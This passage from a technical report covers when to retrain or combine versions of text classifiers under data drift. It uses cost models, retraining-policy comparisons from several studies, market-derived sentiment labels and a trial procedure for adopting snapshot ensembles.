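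The calibrated ensemble doubles the computation per prediction and needs a robust model, so a firm with only ordinary snapshots would have to retrain. A variant that avoids retraining would run the current classifier on both the original post and a copy with company names masked, then average the two scores. Kumar and colleagues did not test this, and the classifier may handle masked posts badly if its training data included none.

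## Deciding when to combine versions and when to retrain

Guo and colleagues tested combining versions on classifiers that they also updated every month, so their result does not show that combining can replace an update. An operator therefore has to decide both how often to retrain and whether to combine versions between updates. The operator can settle most cases by answering four questions in order.

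1. Are recent labels available? Without them, the operator cannot retrain on current conditions, refit the add-on models or check whether combining helps. The choices are to pay for a labelled sample or to use a method that needs only unlabelled text, such as correcting the scores for new label proportions.
2. Were snapshots kept? If not, the operator can only retrain or adjust the current model's inputs and outputs. It should start saving versions now, because three monthly updates are enough to begin testing.
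3. Is the change gradual, recurring or abrupt? Scoring one old snapshot on every later month gives a rough answer. A slow decline suggests gradual drift, a fall followed by a recovery suggests recurring drift, and a fall that lasts suggests an abrupt change. Gradual drift suits a fixed retraining schedule, with combining as a possible extra. Recurring drift is the best case for old snapshots, provided a new model would take long to relearn the old conditions. After an abrupt change to new conditions, every snapshot is out of date, and the operator should retrain as soon as it has enough new labels.
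4. What do an error and a retraining run each cost? If a run costs little compared with the errors it prevents, the operator should first try retraining more often. If a run is expensive, combining might allow longer gaps between updates, though the StockTwits study did not test this.

### What combining costs to run

BERT's detector sends about 24% of posts to two older snapshots as well as the current model, for an average of 1 + 0.24 × 2 = 1.48 passes per post, compared with 3 if every post went through all three models. The live average may be nearer 1.6, because live data would contain more errors than the detector's test set did. The detector adds almost no computation, since its input is a vector that the current model has already computed.

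The gain on StockTwits was three to five more correct labels per 1,000 posts for about 480 extra passes, or roughly 100 to 160 passes per additional correct label. This is cheap for a model as small as BERT, and staff time will probably cost more than computing.

Storing the snapshots also takes little disk space. A model with 110 million parameters takes about 440 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, so three snapshots take about 1.3 gigabytes and three years of monthly versions take about 16. But all three snapshots have to stay in memory, even though most posts need only one. Each snapshot also needs the text cleaning and software it was trained with, so a change to either means testing three models instead of one. If one month's labels were faulty, the model trained on them continues to affect flagged posts for two more months.

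The add-on models also need labeled examples that the classifiers then cannot train on, about 1,750 posts a month on StockTwits. Refitting the detector involves a delay too, because it learns from three months of examples for each model, and the newest two models never have all three months.

### Putting a price on retraining

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat retraining as a choice between two costs. For a given schedule, the total is:

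cost = α × (number of retraining runs) + (sum of the error rates in all periods), where α = c / (eN)

Here c is the cost of one run, e the cost of one error and N the number of predictions per period. Suppose a firm classifies 10,000 posts a month, an error costs 10 cents and a run costs $100, including staff time and checks. Then α = 100/(0.10 × 10,000) = 0.1. A run pays for itself if it lowers the monthly error rates by more than 10 percentage points in total, for example by 3 points in each of four months. The cost of a run also includes energy. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) found that retraining frequency had a large effect on energy use over a year for random forests that predict failures.

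The difficulty is that the error rates lie in the future, and some belong to models that do not exist yet. Regol and colleagues forecast them:

1. Train models on seven past periods and score them on later ones, which gives 21 scores to learn from.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts a model's error rate from when it was trained, when it is used, the gap between the two, and how far the average inputs have recently moved.
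3. Use the forecasts and their uncertainty to estimate the range of total costs with and without retraining now.
4. Retrain if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining. This compares two near-worst cases instead of two averages.

The table shows results for predicting whether electricity prices will rise or fall, over eight periods. ADWIN is a drift detector that triggers retraining when recent data differ from older data. The table uses its more sensitive setting. CARA is an earlier method that also takes cost into account. The last row shows the best schedule in hindsight.

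| Method | Runs, α = 0.1 | Accuracy | Cost | Runs, α = 0.9 | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 |
| ADWIN | 1.2 | 72% | 2.39 | 1.2 | 72% | 3.32 |
| CARA | 0.3 | 66% | 2.73 | 0 | 65% | 2.78 |
| Best possible | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0 | 66% | 2.68 |

The forecasting method retrained more often when the cost of retraining was low, which a detector that does not account for cost cannot do. Over the whole range of α, it had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, though sometimes by very little (0.1293 against 0.1294 on fake reviews). CARA did slightly better on the seventh, flight delays.

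The comparison omits the simplest policy, retraining in every period. At α = 0.1, eight retraining runs would add 0.8 to the total. If accuracy matched the best schedule's 83%, errors would add another 1.36, for a total of 2.16, which is lower than the forecasting method's 2.24. The framework also overstates the benefit of retraining, because it first scores a new model on held-out data from the same period as its training data. A firm would first use a model trained on May data in June, so it should count the benefits from June.

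#### When retraining cannot pay

Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many retraining runs are worthwhile. Let L be the largest possible difference between the error rates of two consecutive models on the same data. Over T periods, the best schedule has at most T − √(α/L) runs. With T = 8, L = 0.01 and α = 0.5, the limit is 0.93, which is less than one run, so the firm should not retrain.

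The limit is loose. On one artificial dataset, it ruled out retraining only above α = 0.96, but the best schedule had already stopped retraining at about 0.5. A direct count gives a tighter limit. A model trained in period t can differ from the original by at most tL and is used for T − t + 1 periods, so retraining saves at most t(T − t + 1)L. With eight periods, this is at most 20L, or 0.2 in this example. The same limit applies to the last run in any schedule with several retraining runs, so retraining is never worthwhile once α is above 0.2.

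*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) offers a simpler rule for a single decision, which is to retrain when the probability of a real shift exceeds the cost of a needless retraining run divided by the cost of keeping an outdated model. If those costs are $100 and $500, the threshold is 20%. The rule depends on an accurate estimate of the probability of a shift, and without labels that estimate is likely to be poor.

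### Fixed schedules and triggers

A firm can retrain on a fixed schedule or wait for signs of a problem. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two approaches in 3,933 experimental runs with a limited number of retrainings. The table shows accuracy on artificial data after the drift began, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

| When to retrain | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
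|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| When the error rate passes a threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| When ADWIN detects drift | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

The fixed schedule performed best under abrupt and gradual drift. The error threshold used most of its budget responding to noise before the drift began, while ADWIN often missed gradual drift and left much of its budget unused. Under recurring drift, the triggers performed better than the schedule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

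The threshold may have been badly set for this test, because it fired at an error rate of 27% and even models on the fixed schedule averaged about 30% errors after an abrupt change. Dasari also used a simple linear classifier and assumed that labels arrive immediately. When the classifier instead updated after every labelled example, never fully retraining it did as well as any schedule (77.4% against 77.1%).

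If training and deployment take longer than the interval between scheduled runs, some runs cannot start, and this should hold for any model. In Dasari's test, the firm missed every other run when the delay was 520 steps and the interval was 500.

#### Checking a new model before it takes over

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a more cautious system on 13 data streams. It retrains only if a detector reports drift, enough labels have arrived and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If the detector reports drift but another condition isn't met, the system alerts a person. A new model handles 20% of the traffic before taking all of it, and the system returns to the old model if the new one does worse.

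When a retraining run cost no more than five errors, simple policies that retrained often did best. The cautious system beat scheduled retraining, detector-triggered retraining and doing nothing at the same cost on only four streams, and only within a range of costs. Depending on the stream, that range started at about 40 to 240 errors per run and ended at about 960 to 2,000, above which doing nothing was better. In the example with α = 0.1, a run costs the same as 1,000 errors, so a firm with ordinary costs could well fall within this range.

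Caution also makes the system slow to adapt. One full cycle needed about 6,400 examples, and the system did poorly on streams that changed faster than that. On one real stream with recurring changes, retraining every 2,700 examples did best. This conflicts with Dasari's result for recurring drift, but Dasari allowed at most 20 runs, too few to follow every change closely. Frequent retraining is therefore a reasonable response to recurring drift if the firm can afford it.

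The best retraining interval also varies between datasets. In *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025), the best interval for predicting sales was three to four weeks on one dataset and eight to ten on another. A firm can find its own best interval by simulating past months with several different ones.

#### Controlling reliability over time

For some firms, a classifier whose quality fluctuates is a problem even if its average quality is good. A lender, for instance, may have to get its approval thresholds reviewed again whenever the scores shift. Rahman and Tabassum therefore measure volatility, the sum of the average absolute year-to-year changes in AUC and calibration error. Their loan study compared four policies over nine annual windows, from 2010 to 2018. A recalibration costs 1 unit and a retraining run costs 5.

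| Policy | AUC | Calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Act only on drift | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The last policy does nothing when the inputs have barely changed. It recalibrates after a moderate change if calibration is poor, and retrains after a severe one. In nine years it retrained once and recalibrated twice. Those actions add up to 7 units, so the reported 12 seems to include the initial training, which the "never update" row leaves out.

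This policy kept about 60% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining, at roughly a quarter of the cost. The evidence that it is also more stable is weaker. Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds using the same nine years on which they tested it, and the uncertainty ranges for volatility overlap heavily. The volatility measure also counts improvements as instability. A nearby setting with one fewer recalibration had higher volatility (0.035) than this policy but lower calibration error (0.026). The test also assumes that each year's defaults are known immediately, whereas a real lender waits months or years for them.

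### When the market supplies the labels

Labels are often the largest part of the cost of retraining. In *FinSMART*, Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic (2026) avoid this cost by using share prices as labels to train Llama-3-8B, a language model, to judge the sentiment of financial news. An article is labelled positive if the company's shares rose on the day of publication and beat the S&P 500 index by more than 0.5 percentage points. It is labelled negative if the shares fell and trailed the index by more than 0.5 points, and neutral otherwise. Labels for each day's news are available by the time the market closes.

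The researchers retrained the model every six months on all the articles so far, and traded on its scores from January 2019 to June 2021. The retrained model earned a cumulative return of 406%, compared with 265% for a version trained only on data up to 2018. Its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 2.41, compared with 1.97. The rank correlation between the scores and the next day's returns improved much less, from 0.061 to 0.065. The initial training took eight hours on one graphics processor.

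With labels and computing this cheap, regular retraining is the obvious first choice. But the comparison covers only retraining every six months and never retraining, so it doesn't show that six months is the best interval. The return calculation also leaves out trading costs, which matter for a portfolio that changes every day.

These labels also measure something different from sentiment. A post complaining about Tesla on a day when its shares jumped would count as positive. Training on such labels could strengthen the spurious link between the company's name and the bullish label. A firm that wants to predict prices may accept this, but one that wants to know what investors think still needs people to label posts.

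If such a firm wanted to combine versions, storing them would take little space. The system trains only 13.6 million added parameters, about 0.17% of the total, so each version could be saved as a small add-on to one shared model.

### A trial before adoption

A firm with an archive of snapshots and labelled posts can test combining without any risk to its users:

1. Divide the past months into an earlier part for fitting and a later part for testing, ideally with a year or more in each.
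2. Using only the earlier part, choose the number of snapshots, the weights and the detector's settings. Write down the results that would justify adoption.
3. Go through the later months in order. For each one, run the latest model alone, a plain average of the snapshots and the chosen method on the same posts. If the plan includes refitting the add-on models, use only labels that would have arrived by then.
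4. Record accuracy, F1 for each class and the number of model passes, month by month.
5. For every label that the chosen method changed, record whether the change was right.

Sadeghian and colleagues use a standard test for counts like these when they decide whether to promote a new model:

z = (corrected − spoiled) / √(corrected + spoiled)

If the method corrects 220 labels and makes 180 correct ones wrong, z = (220 − 180)/√(220 + 180) = 2. If the changes were no better than coin flips, z would exceed 1.64 less than 5% of the time. When 55% of changes are right, it takes about 270 changes to reach 1.64. Posts from the same month tend to share errors, so the number needed in practice is higher, and the firm should also check that the gain appears in most months.

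Any of these results should stop the rollout:

- The latest model alone does as well as the chosen method. It has been a hard baseline to beat in other tests of old snapshots.
- The plain average does as well as the chosen method. The firm could then consider the average, which is simpler.
- The whole gain comes from one or two months, or the worst month is worse than the firm can accept.
- F1 falls on the class that matters most, such as bearish posts, even if the overall average rises.
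- The errors avoided are worth less than the extra computing, labels and staff time.
- Spending the same money on more frequent retraining prevents more errors.

If the method passes, the firm can run it alongside the live system for a month or two without using the labels it produces, which would reveal practical faults such as mismatched software. The test should not be too strict, though. When a retraining run was counted as no worse than one error, Sadeghian and colleagues' system did better on 11 of the 13 streams without its trial stage, which had rejected many new models that would have helped.
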